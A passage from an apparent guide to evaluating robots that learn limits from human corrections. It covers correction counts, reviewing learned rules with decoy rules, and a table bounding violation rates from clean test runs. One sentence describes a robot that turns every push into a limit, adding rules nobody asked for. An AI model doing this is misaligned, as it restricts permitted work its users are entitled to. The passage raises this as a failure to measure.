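Another useful measure is the number of corrections a person makes before the robot's behaviour settles, for example before ten runs in a row without a push. These runs count only if the person was watching. The person should also practise first, because Wang and colleagues found that people missed more corrections in the first half of a session than in the second. A robot that turns every push into a limit may settle fastest, so this measure is of little use without a count of false rules.

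The questionnaire in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* asks about a related problem, in which the robot responds to a correction by also changing parts of the task that were already right. For the mug, the experimenter can measure this directly by checking whether a push away from the laptop also made the arm tilt the mug more.

After a month, the experimenter should go through the robot's list of rules with the person who pushed it, and count the rules she doesn't want and the rules she wants that are missing. People may approve a rule just because it sounds sensible, so it helps to add a few invented rules to the list. If she approves those too, her approval of the others is weak evidence. The experimenter should also test each rule in the fourth scene, which leaves out whatever passing event was present when she pushed the robot.

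### How many clean runs are enough

A robot that never breaks a limit during a test may still break it at home. If the true chance of a violation on each run is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean test at least 5 per cent of the time is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence:

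| Runs with no violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty runs without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 5 per cent. If the mug passes the laptop twice a day, a 5 per cent rate would mean about three violations a month. One violation in 60 runs raises the bound to 7.7 per cent. Bahety and colleagues' steam-handle rule prevented ten collisions out of ten, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

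The formula is also valid only if the runs are independent. If a planner computes the same path every time from the same stored rule, 60 repeats provide little more evidence than one. Suppose 12 people each contribute five clean runs. If the robot's errors come mainly from misreading a person, each person's five runs will tend to succeed or fail together, and the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 60. With a sample of 12, the bound is 22 per cent.

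A test run should count only if the robot had something to gain by breaking the limit. Otherwise, a robot that had stored the correction as a preference would pass too.
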